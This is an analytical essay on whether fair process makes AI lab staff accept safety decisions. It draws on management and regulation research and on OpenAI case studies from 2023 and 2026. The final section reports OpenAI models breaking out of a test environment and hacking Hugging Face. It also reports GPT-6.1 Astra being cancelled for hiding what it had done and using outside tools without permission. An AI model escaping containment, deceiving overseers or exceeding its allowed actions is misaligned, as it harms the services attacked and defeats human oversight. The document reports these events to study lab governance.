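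There is also evidence that a respected institution can make people more willing to accept a loss. In a nationally representative experiment reported in *Losing but Accepting*, Gibson, Lodge and Woodson showed people symbols of judicial authority, such as a robe and a gavel. Among people who saw the symbols, disappointment with a ruling was no longer associated with willingness to challenge it. This is consistent with Skitka, who also found that many people accept rulings they disagree with. But a lab's safety committee has far less prestige than the Supreme Court.

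### Two engineers and one release

The evidence suggests that the fair process effect should be weakest among people who think the decision itself is morally wrong. Suppose a lab releases a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software, over the objections of two engineers, Leila and Tom. Leila thinks the lab has no right to expose millions of people to attacks for the sake of a product. Tom wanted six more weeks of testing and would have had no objection after that. A review panel heard them both, checked the test results, published its reasons and approved the release.

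Tom doesn't know whether the extra testing would have found anything, so he can learn something from the quality of the review. If the panel applied the same standard as last time and explained why the remaining tests could wait, he has some reason to think he was too cautious. But if it reran a failed test until the model passed, he has reason to be angry. Fair process should help with Tom, though the Swedish results suggest it won't help much.

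Leila may agree that the panel treated her politely and still think no panel could make the release acceptable. She may also decide that it never seriously considered her argument. Her trust in the leadership could fall even after an excellent review, just as moral opponents of assisted suicide lost respect for the Court. A staff poll in favour of the release is unlikely to change her mind, since people with moral convictions resist majority opinion as well as authority. They also tend to feel a duty to act, which may affect whether someone like Leila takes her concerns outside the company.

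The lab should still hear her, because she might be right. Hearing her can improve the decision even if it doesn't make her more likely to accept it.

The words "reckless" and "premature" are only a rough guide to who holds a moral conviction. Tom might think it immoral to skip six weeks of testing, and Leila might just be using strong language. A lab could study this by asking its staff the two standard questions about moral conviction in an anonymous survey before a release, then checking whether the review made less difference to those who scored high.

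Leila's position also differs from most of those in this research because it depends partly on evidence. A test result would not change the mind of someone who believes that assisted suicide is always wrong. Leila believes on principle that the lab may not gamble with other people's safety, but her objection also rests on an estimate of how dangerous this model is. Good evidence could change that estimate without changing her principle. If outside testers showed that the model could find only flaws that existing tools already catch, she might no longer think the release reckless. So before the review begins, the panel should ask her what result would change her mind. If she names one, the lab can run the test, but if she says that nothing would, more meetings are unlikely to persuade her.

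## Subsidiary managers, nursing-home directors and politicians: fair process among people with power

Most of the people in the studies so far had little power over the authority and usually knew less than it did. A driver cannot refuse a breath test, and Greenberg's factory workers could not audit the president's cash-flow charts. But a senior researcher at an AI lab may understand a model better than the executives who decide whether to release it, and can often find a job with a rival. The closest comparisons are with people who have some power or expertise, such as managers of foreign subsidiaries, directors of nursing homes, product developers and politicians.

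### What subsidiary managers want from head office

A multinational's head office sets strategy, and managers in each country have to carry it out. A plan that is good for the company may be bad for one country's business, and head office is too far away to watch closely. W. Chan Kim and Renée Mauborgne, strategy researchers at the business school INSEAD, studied 19 such companies. In *Fair Process* (2003), they recall top executives who could not understand why subsidiary managers withheld information and sabotaged plans they had agreed to. Managers who thought the process was fair trusted head office and cooperated, while those who thought it unfair "hoarded ideas and dragged their feet".

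In *A Procedural Justice Model of Strategic Decision Making* (1995), Kim and Mauborgne define a fair strategy process by five features:

- Head office and the subsidiaries communicate in both directions.
- Subsidiaries can challenge and refute head office's views.
- Head office knows the subsidiaries' local situation.
- Head office gives a full account of its final decisions.
- Head office applies the same procedure to every subsidiary.

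Most of these are the familiar criteria of voice, explanation and consistency. Local knowledge is closest to Leventhal's accuracy criterion, but it concerns the decision-makers themselves, and it probably matters more to experts than to most people. For example, a researcher may get little from a hearing before executives who cannot follow her argument.

Kim and Mauborgne (1993), in *Procedural Justice, Attitudes, and Subsidiary Top Management Compliance*, used data from two points in time to test whether fair process increased subsidiary managers' compliance with head office's decisions. They concluded that it did, both directly and by increasing managers' commitment, trust and satisfaction with the outcome. The effects were stronger in global industries, where subsidiaries depend heavily on one another, than in industries where each country's business is largely independent. Teams in an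 AI lab that share computing power and work on one model are more like subsidiaries in a global industry.

Another of their studies, *Procedural justice and managers’ in-role and extra-role behavior* (1996), examined how 119 subsidiary heads responded to decisions about dividing resources across the company. Managers were more committed to supporting the decisions when the process was fair, and the more committed managers showed more spontaneous cooperation and did more creative work beyond their formal duties.

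The strength of this evidence depends on who reports the compliance. A manager who says on one questionnaire that head office is fair and that he follows its decisions may just be content in his job or want to look loyal. A head-office executive's rating would avoid that problem, but head office sees only part of what a distant subsidiary does. Collecting data twice helps to establish whether perceived fairness or compliance came first but, as with the interviews of dismissed workers, can't rule out a common cause. For example, managers of a subsidiary that is doing well might both get more attention from head office and find its orders easier to follow.

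Kim and Mauborgne make much stronger claims for business readers. In *Making Global Strategies Work* (MIT Sloan Management Review), they argue that due process motivates subsidiary heads more than pay, monitoring, rewards or punishments do. In *Fair Process*, they write that outcomes matter "no more than the fairness of the processes that produce them". This claim is hard to reconcile with the Swedish experiments, where the outcome mattered far more than the procedure. Those experiments measured acceptance of a single decision by people who had no task to carry out afterwards, so managers may really respond differently. But a survey of managers may also exaggerate the effect of process, since people tend to judge a process by its result.

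Their description of how professionals resist is more persuasive. Executives and professionals rarely go on strike, but they can withhold their ideas. Kim and Mauborgne describe a computer maker that formed a team to develop a new workstation. Early on, the members from manufacturing and marketing proposed building a prototype, but the powerful design engineers ignored them. The design turned out to be hard to manufacture and its software inadequate. The manufacturing and marketing staff had known about both problems but said little and waited for them to surface, when they were very expensive to fix.

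It is only an anecdote, but the same thing would be very dangerous in an AI lab. An evaluator who has given up arguing may still run every test the safety framework requires but not mention an odd result that the framework doesn't cover, and compliance records would not show the omission.

Head office may also misjudge how fair it seems. Zobel (2018), in *Contextualizing the Coordination of Multinational Corporations*, found that subunits implemented fewer corporate practices when they and head office disagreed about how fair their dealings were. She had expected these disagreements to follow cultural differences, but they did not. In a separate study, she found that subunits compared themselves with one another and that the resulting envy also reduced implementation. A team whose project the lab halts will look at which projects the lab allowed to continue, so leaders need to be able to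 explain why they halted that project and not the others.

### Nursing homes under inspection

A study of Australian nursing homes is a stricter test because inspectors, rather than the managers themselves, judged compliance. In 1987 the Australian government moved to take over nursing-home inspections from the states and introduced 31 standards on matters such as health care, privacy and safety. *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) followed homes around the four largest cities through two inspections, mostly 18 to 20 months apart. At least two inspectors, one of them a trained nurse, visited each home for six and a half hours on average and rated it on every standard. They then discussed the ratings with the home's staff and sometimes went back for more information before finishing their report.

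The study measured compliance by the number of standards a home met at the second inspection, after adjusting for its score at the first. These ratings were very reliable. When independent inspectors rated the same 50 homes, their results correlated at 0.93 to 0.96.

The homes' chief executives, called directors of nursing, judged how fair the process was. The table shows how closely each aspect of fairness correlated with their satisfaction with the inspection programme, and whether it predicted better compliance after the researchers accounted for other influences.

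| Facet | What the directors judged | Correlation with satisfaction | Predicted better compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Whether inspectors heard them, took notice and let their views influence the ratings | 0.44 | Yes |
| Ethicality | Whether inspectors respected their rights | 0.46 | No |
| Correctability | How easily they could get complaints heard and mistakes corrected | 0.44 | No |
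| Consistency | Whether inspectors treated different homes alike | 0.38 | No |
| Impartiality | Whether inspectors were free of bias about race, sex, age and so on | 0.27 | No |
| Accuracy | How many of the first inspection's 31 ratings they agreed with | 0.08 | No |
| All except accuracy, combined | | 0.54 | No |

Fairness was much more closely related to satisfaction than the ratings were (0.01 for the first inspection and 0.15 for the second). But overall fairness did not significantly predict whether a home improved. Each extra point on the ten-point fairness scale went with 0.15 more standards met (margin of error about −0.24 to +0.54). The study therefore provides no evidence of a useful effect, but it can't rule one out, because at the upper figure a director's move from one end of the scale to the other would go with five more standards met.

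The directors' expectations of being caught and punished did not predict improvement either, but praise did. Inspectors reported how often they praised homes, and one standard deviation more praise was associated with about 1.5 more standards met.

The result for control supports Thibaut and Walker, who thought control was the most important part of fair procedure. It was the only significant result out of six, but it is less likely to be a fluke because Makkai and Braithwaite had predicted it from their observations of 58 inspections. But the directors answered the questions about control after the second inspection report, so those whose homes had just improved may have been more inclined to say that inspectors listened to them.

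Another possibility is that directors who argued well talked the inspectors into better ratings. Makkai and Braithwaite acknowledge this but argue that inspectors would not have agreed so closely with one another if their ratings were easy to influence. But 49% of the directors thought that what they said at the first inspection had influenced its final ratings, and about 19% disagreed. If the ratings were hard to influence, many of these directors overestimated their effect, as the students who spoke too late in the 1990 experiment may have done.

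The measure of control also combines being heard with influencing the result, the two things a lab most needs to tell apart. A good meeting is enough if only being heard matters, but if managers comply because they helped to shape the result, the lab has to let its staff change something. A New Jersey inspector said nursing homes there seldom appealed when the state stopped them from admitting new residents, because the ban ended as soon as they fixed the problem. That gave the homes a form of control that required no meeting. A lab could halt a training run on similar terms by stating which test the model has to pass before work resumes and letting the team decide how to pass it.

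Directors of nursing were unusually content with their inspectors, so the other facets might matter more where relations are worse. People who run organisations can act on their resentment in ways that harm others. The head of an American nursing-home association told the researchers that an owner who resents a fine will take the money out of food or medical supplies instead of profits, and blame the officials for what happens to the patients.

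Personal contact may matter too. In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy*, Rorie, Simpson and colleagues (2018) gave business professionals hypothetical situations and found that fairness and legitimacy predicted corporate misconduct only when managers had direct contact with the regulator. The study measured only stated intentions, but its results suggest that a lab's written safety framework will do little by itself for people who never meet anyone responsible for applying it.

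### Management teams and product developers

The studies of subsidiary managers and nursing directors were not experiments, so other things may have shaped the participants' views of fairness. Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza ran an experiment in 1995 with management teams whose members already worked together. They examined how far a leader considered the members' input and how far that input influenced the decision. Both affected how fair members thought the procedure was, and in turn their commitment to the decision, their attachment to the team and their trust in the leader. Perceived fairness explained only part of the effects on commitment, attachment and trust.

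This is good evidence that fair process affects managers' attitudes. But the researchers defined commitment as accepting the decision and intending to cooperate in carrying it out, and managers who intend to cooperate may still do what suits their own department.

*Fairness from the Top* (Li, Bingham and Umphress, 2007) studied members of new product development projects, whose work is closer to that of an AI lab. It examined whether members who thought procedures were fair also solved problems together more. That link was stronger when the business environment was more uncertain, as fairness heuristic theory would predict. This is relevant to frontier AI development, which is extremely uncertain.

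The link was weaker where members perceived more organisational commitment, the opposite of what Li and colleagues had expected. People who already feel committed to a project may work on its problems together whatever they think of the procedures. If so, fair process would matter most for the least committed, and a lab might gain more from it with new hires or an acquired team than with people who have been there since the start.

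The product developers and the managers in the experiment had not necessarily lost an argument. The directors of nursing are the closest example of professionals facing an adverse decision by other professionals, but most of them agreed with nearly all of their ratings. None of these studies follows scientists, physicians or engineers who had work they believed in cancelled, or who thought a decision to go ahead was dangerous.

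### Politicians judging the same process

Esaiasson and Öhberg (2020), in *The moment you decide, you divide*, ran parallel experiments on large samples of Swedish politicians and citizens. Participants read about a controversial policy decision, and the researchers varied both the outcome and how fair the process was. Both groups rated the process as fairer when they liked the decision, and this bias was stronger among the politicians, even though they make decisions for a living.

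The difference came from how engaged the politicians were in policy. If that is right, an ordinary citizen who cares just as much should be about as biased. Many AI researchers have thought about the dangers of AI for years and care intensely about what their lab does. On this evidence, they will be worse than the public at recognising that a process was fair when it went against them.

The bias may also be hard to correct. *Motivated reasoning and policy information* reports that politicians are more resistant than the general public to attempts to reduce this kind of bias. Telling a lab's staff to judge the process separately from the result is therefore unlikely to help much. The lab could instead get people to agree on the procedure before anyone knows whom it will favour.

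Executives are likely to have the same bias in the opposite direction. A chief executive who wanted to release a model, and did, will tend to remember the review as thorough. Together with Zobel's findings, this suggests that a lab's leaders should not certify that its process was fair.

### The cost of promising a hearing

Fair process takes time, and some safety decisions can't wait. Geisler Asmussen, Foss and Nell (2019), in *The Role of Procedural Justice for Global Strategy and Subsidiary Initiatives*, use game theory to work out when a company is better off if its managers expect fair treatment. They present a mathematical model but no data.

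In the model, a subsidiary first decides whether to start a project, such as a new product for its own market. Head office would prefer a version that suits the whole company, and chooses among three responses:

- It can leave the project alone and gain nothing.
- It can impose the change at once. It then gains *G*, the benefit of the change, or *G* − *b* if the subsidiary's manager retaliates by slacking or sabotage.
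- It can consult the manager before making the change, and gain *G* − *g*, where *g* is the cost of a fair procedure, including delay.

Retaliation also harms the subsidiary, by an amount *b*, so a purely self-interested manager would never retaliate. But a manager who expected fair treatment and did not get it feels resentment *d*, which retaliation relieves. He retaliates when *d* is greater than *b*. The more strongly managers expect fair process, the larger *d* is.

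In the example, *G* is 0.28, *b* is 0.5 and *g* is 0.6. When expectations are low (*d* = 0.2), managers put up with an imposed change, so head office imposes it. When expectations are high (*d* = 0.6), head office does nothing, because both alternatives would bring a loss. Imposing the change would bring 0.28 − 0.5 = −0.22, and consulting would bring 0.28 − 0.6 = −0.32. The table shows what the company earns.

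| | Low expectations of fairness | High expectations of fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Project barely worthwhile for the subsidiary | 0 (the manager expects head office to interfere and never starts) | 1.18 (the manager starts, and head office leaves the project alone) |
| Project very worthwhile for the subsidiary | 1.71 (the manager starts, and head office imposes the change) | 1.43 (the manager starts, and head office leaves the project alone) |

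High expectations help the company when managers would otherwise be too discouraged to start anything. When managers would have started anyway, those expectations prevent a change worth 0.28. Geisler Asmussen and colleagues think this happened at the computer maker Acer in the 1990s. Acer had a strong tradition of letting its subsidiaries make their own decisions, and head office did not interfere when the American subsidiary designed a home computer, the Aspire. The computer suited American buyers but needed many costly changes for other markets.

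A promise of fair process, meant to make safety decisions more acceptable, can keep an AI lab from acting on a moderately worrying test result. Suppose a lab has promised its researchers a full hearing before it halts any training run. A test then suggests that the model in training may be able to get around the lab's security. If the danger looks extreme, *G* is large, and the lab will stop the run at once and accept the researchers' anger. If the danger looks moderate, breaking the promise may seem to do more harm than the halt would do good, and a two-week hearing would come too late to be useful, so the lab leaves the run going.

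The model assumes that consultation removes all resentment, which is implausible for someone with a strong moral conviction that the decision is wrong. It also assumes that imposing a decision takes no management time, when in practice it can lead to months of argument.

Kim and Mauborgne disagree that fair process is slow. In their 1995 paper, on 63 units that made global strategy decisions, they say that it helps companies decide rapidly because it gives head office the information it needs. *Fair Process* describes an elevator manufacturer, which they call Elco, that wanted to reorganise its factories in a hurry. Managers at its Chester plant announced the new system in a 30-minute meeting without explaining why the company needed it. Labour relations there had been so good that the workers had voted out their own union, but within months quality was collapsing and some employees were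 refusing assignments. The managers then had to hold more than 20 meetings to apologise, and many more to explain.

At the company's other plant, High Park, which had a strong union, managers explained the business problem from the beginning and let employees help design the system. The change went smoothly. But High Park went second, after the company had learned from its mistakes, and its workers heard early on that nobody would lose a job because of an improvement an employee made, so they got a better outcome as well as a better process. Three years later, employees at both plants thought the new system was an improvement, but those at Chester were still angry about how the company had introduced it.

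Both accounts can be right, because consulting people before an emergency can save time during it. A lab could agree with its researchers in advance which test results will stop a run immediately, who can order the stop, and how many days later the team will get a hearing that could restart it. The lab can follow that agreement even if the results arrive on a Friday night. The Swedish experiments on school closures also suggest that explaining a decision afterwards, and letting people help carry it out, does some good.

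Breaking a promise may also do longer-term harm. Kim and Mauborgne observe that employees who have lost trust in management demand detailed, inflexible rules so that managers can never again act unfairly. After one badly handled emergency halt, a lab's staff might insist on procedures that would make the next halt too slow.

### Expertise and power

People in these studies tended to have both expertise and power, but the two should have different effects. Expertise helps people judge the reasons for a decision. If fairness heuristic theory is right, a researcher who can read the test results herself should care less about whether she got a hearing and more about whether the explanation is correct. But the results for politicians suggest that she may be quick to find faults in a test whose result she dislikes.

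In the nursing-home study, directors who agreed with more of their ratings were hardly more satisfied than the others. This is only weak evidence that even experts don't care much whether a decision is correct, because 60% of the directors agreed with at least 30 of the 31 ratings, which left very little disagreement to study.

Powerful people can do more about a decision they think is unfair. A subsidiary manager can quietly drop a plan, and sought-after researchers can leave together, as most of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in November 2023. Because powerful people have these options, perceived fairness should affect their behaviour more than other people's. It affected whether litigants accepted arbitration awards they were free to reject, and Makkai and Braithwaite cite an American study that found a similar effect among people acting for companies.

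A lab has a reason to be most careful with the people who could hurt it by leaving, but they aren't always the people who know most about a particular risk. A contractor who runs safety tests for six months may be the only person to notice that one of them is faulty. She has no shares, no audience and perhaps no other job to go to, so the lab can ignore her without provoking resistance, but it would then be relying on a faulty test when it released a model.

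## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, and the directors had agreed to take him back.

Much of the evidence about those five days comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its charitable mission. OpenAI's directors and executives had to testify under oath. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The case was about OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

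### The five days

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI through its board, which governed everything the company did. The nonprofit's bylaws let a majority of directors remove another director in writing, without a meeting or warning. Four of the six directors signed Altman's dismissal on 16 November: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

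At the outside directors' request, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo making the case against Altman. It opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In testimony posted online as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said he sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He said he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear".

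Altman learned of his dismissal minutes before it happened. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no warning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he couldn't get clear answers from the directors and thought the affair was "amateur city", according to Courthouse News.

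Over the weekend hundreds of employees campaigned online for Altman's return. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The directors talked to Altman about coming back and, briefly, to the rival lab Anthropic about a merger. On Sunday they announced that they stood by their decision. They replaced Murati, who had been trying to rehire Altman, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Even Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

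On Monday Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group and offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. In a letter, OpenAI staff threatened to resign unless the board did. That day the letter had signatures from 745 of about 770 employees (97%), and the total later passed 750. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

The board gave in on Tuesday, and Altman returned as chief executive. He and Brockman did not get back their board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former technology executive, and Larry Summers, an economist, joined the board.

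### How fair the process was

The table scores the dismissal against the main criteria of fair process.

| Criterion | What the board did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | It heard neither Altman nor Brockman, and did not consult Microsoft or the staff at large | Failed |
| Neutrality | The outside directors held no shares, but Sutskever both assembled the evidence and voted on it | Disputed |
| Accuracy | It had documents and senior witnesses, but left important claims unchecked | Weak |
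| Explanation | It gave a true reason in one sentence, with no examples | Weak |
| Chance of correction | It offered no appeal, and reversed itself under pressure and not because of new evidence | Failed |

The lack of voice is the easiest failure to establish, because the directors' own testimony supports it. Toner testified that Altman and Brockman had no chance to give their side and that the board never pulled their personnel files, as Field and Lopatto report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (2026).

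On accuracy, Sutskever admitted that he had not spoken to several people whose experiences the memo described, saying "It didn't occur to me." For example, he heard the memo's claim that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour from Murati, who had heard it from another executive. But Murati had first-hand knowledge of many of the other episodes, and the directors had some evidence of their own. They had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*.

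Neutrality is harder to judge. Sutskever had wanted Altman out for at least a year and had waited until most directors were not "obviously friendly with Sam". Toner had recently published an article that praised Anthropic, and Sutskever had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board. Altman's supporters could reasonably doubt that two of the four votes were impartial. But Toner and McCauley testified that Altman had resisted the board's oversight, and any board in that position will be in conflict with the person it is judging. Altman denies that he was dishonest.

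In its public announcement, the board referred to a "deliberative review process", but Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced.

Sutskever's fear that Altman would stop the discussions is a serious argument for secrecy. A hearing would have given Altman time to organise, and he needed only a weekend to do so after the dismissal. But the need for secrecy doesn't excuse the poor explanation, since the directors could have prepared a fuller one to give staff on the Friday afternoon.

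The board also needed Murati to defend the decision. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes Toner as saying that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her own complaints had influenced the board. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see what would happen and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati had apparently wanted the board to establish the decision's legitimacy before she would serve. The board and Murati were each relying on the other to persuade the staff, and nobody persuaded them.

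### Did poor process sink the decision?

The board may have lost because it handled the dismissal badly. The staff seemed to think so, and in their letter they blamed "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" for endangering the company. Earlier research also found that people react most strongly when a bad outcome comes with an unfair process, and the dismissal fits that description well.

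But the signatories wanted the board to resign and Altman to return, and did not ask for a hearing or an inquiry. Some may have thought that directors who had behaved like this could not run a fair second process. Others may have wanted Altman back whatever the process, and complained about it because that was easier to defend in public. People who dislike a decision tend to rate the procedure as less fair, so the signatories would probably have criticised the process in either case.

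There are at least four other explanations for the revolt.

**Money.** Investors were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested shares, according to The Verge (2026), although he testified that he was not worried about losing them. People don't always follow their financial interests. Markov, a former employee, joined a court filing in Musk's suit even though, as he told Fortune (2025), much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares. But he had already left the company, and people who join such filings are unlikely to be typical.

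**Loyalty to Altman.** Brockman and the three researchers resigned on the first day, before employees had a letter to sign or an offer of jobs at Microsoft, which suggests they were loyal to Altman. But the number of signatures on the letter overstates employees' loyalty, since Murati and Sutskever signed after supplying much of the case against him. Toner later said many employees feared retaliation if they did not support him.

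*Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, but denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. The offer made it much less risky for employees to threaten to leave, but it doesn't explain why they wanted to. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed the letter threatening to leave because she feared everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

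Employees might have thought removing Altman was a mistake however carefully the board had done it. Some objected more to the consequences than to the dismissal itself. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever said he signed the employee letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. By then the threat to the company came largely from the other signatures, so his was partly a reaction to theirs.

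The number of signatures is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. 97% of employees had signed and only about 25 had not, so there is almost no variation to explain. The order in which people signed would be more useful, especially alongside records of their shares and private messages from that weekend.

| Explanation | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Poor process | Employees privately said they would accept the dismissal if a proper inquiry supported it |
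| Money | People with the most shares to sell signed early, and new hires with none signed late |
| Loyalty | People who had worked closely with Altman signed early, whatever shares they held |
| Microsoft's offer | Few people were ready to resign before the offer, and many were soon after it |
| Disagreement with the outcome | People who knew the board's full reasons still opposed the dismissal |

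There is a little evidence on the last of these. Murati texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons", and Sutskever had written many of the reasons down. Both had an explanation and still signed the employees' letter. They are only two people, with unusual motives, but their behaviour suggests that a better announcement would not have been enough on its own.

The bad process probably harmed the board. It left the directors with no one to defend them publicly and gave wavering employees nothing to weigh against the calls from Altman's side. One case with no comparison can't show whether a good process would have saved the decision.

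### Was it a safety decision?

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents to review the events. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" and had described its reasons accurately, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, notice to key stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond.

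The review concluded that the board dismissed the chief executive because of a breakdown of trust. According to the summary, WilmerHale ruled out several other motives, including concerns about product safety and security, the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances and its statements to investors and customers.

This finding should be treated with caution because Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI did not publish the full report. Sutskever, however, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the two men's independence. Later testimony also shows that some of the distrust concerned safety. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, as Harrison Dupré reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very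 Interesting Stuff* (2026). The directors also saw the deployment of GPT-4 in India before its safety review as a warning sign, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

Yet Murati called her own concerns "completely management related", and Sutskever conceded that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo, the model in the memo, had gone through the safety board.

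These accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate whether a product was safe from whether the board could oversee safety. The directors complained that they couldn't rely on what Altman told them, and they needed reliable information to oversee the company, including its safety work. None of them has testified that a particular model was too dangerous to release. David Schizer, a governance expert paid by Musk's side, made a similar distinction in court. Asked to assume that Altman had released a model without a required safety review and lied about it, he said a board could not accept that even if the model proved safe.

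The dismissal was neither a restrictive nor a permissive decision, though it could have affected many later decisions of both kinds. When the board announced it, they named no danger that staff could weigh against the loss of their chief executive. The staff's revolt is therefore poor evidence of how they would respond if their employer justified a halt by citing a failed safety test.

### Leaving together

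In this case, formal authority did not secure compliance from staff who could leave together. OpenAI's rules entitled the directors to dismiss Altman, and WilmerHale agreed. The directors therefore had at least some normative legitimacy, but very little perceived legitimacy among the people who had to keep working under their decision.

A company can usually replace one researcher who resigns, and that researcher bears the burden of moving. But if nearly everyone leaves for the same employer, the company can no longer function, while the staff keep their colleagues and their leader. Each signature also makes it safer for the next person to sign. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power, so Altman's team could have resumed similar work there, outside the control of the nonprofit's board.

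When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied, in effect, that this could be consistent with its mission. A board whose purpose is safety can hold that view and be willing to lose the company. But if the same people then build the same systems for someone else, losing the company may not make anyone safer.

Few employees have this kind of power. It required a leader to unite behind, a rich employer ready to hire everyone, and a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. In 2024, OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI. About half the team's members, including Campbell, left the company, but the team stayed closed.

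## OpenAI pauses training and cancels a model, August and September 2026

OpenAI's management named specific dangers when it halted some of the company's research in the summer of 2026, unlike the board that dismissed Altman in 2023. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused AI development over safety. The decisions delayed researchers' work and deprived customers of a product, and fair process is supposed to make such restrictions easier to accept.

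### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also spent two weeks without reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success.)

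OpenAI was also concerned about Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the attack. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced a pause on any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

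Most of what is known about the later decisions on Astra comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring |
| 7 August | Pause in Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | Possible Critical cyber capability |
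| By 18 August | Largest planned training run on hold, until 28 August | To gather evidence of safe behaviour and secure the training environment |
| 3 September | Release of GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards had reduced the risk enough |
| 28 September | Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception, and actions beyond its instructions |

OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was Critical by the time it released the model. It gave businesses access first so that they could fix vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

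OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had raised concerns during testing. The model hid what it had or had not done, and it used outside tools in ways its task did not call for, without asking permission. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation the same day. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

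In its September account, OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face attack, not to Astra's capabilities. The distinction matters because OpenAI already had a written rule for Critical models, but for an emergency like the attack, its framework had only a fast track for reviewing urgent risks.

### Who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test a model and write reports on what it can do and how well its safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the reports and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice or act without it. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

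The chief executive or his designate also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms and can be reappointed, so an adviser who keeps recommending delays can stay only if the person whose plans she is delaying reappoints her.

A research team has no right to appeal a halt. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold very sensitive details. Employees can also report a suspected breach of the framework or a problem with how the company applies it. Reporting is more useful to someone who thinks a release broke the rules than to someone whose project the company stopped under those rules.

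For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope and results of its tests and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions to protect safety or intellectual property. It makes no such commitment for halts and cancellations, so its August posts went further than the framework required. But the posts do not mention what the advisory group recommended or who made the final decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group asked for a longer pause than it got.

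### How fair each decision was

| Decision | Voice | Neutrality | Explanation | Chance of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause | Unknown | Fairly good | Good, but public only afterwards | Good |
| Hold on Astra work and the largest run | Unknown | Fairly good | Good | Good |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Weak | Very good | Partial |
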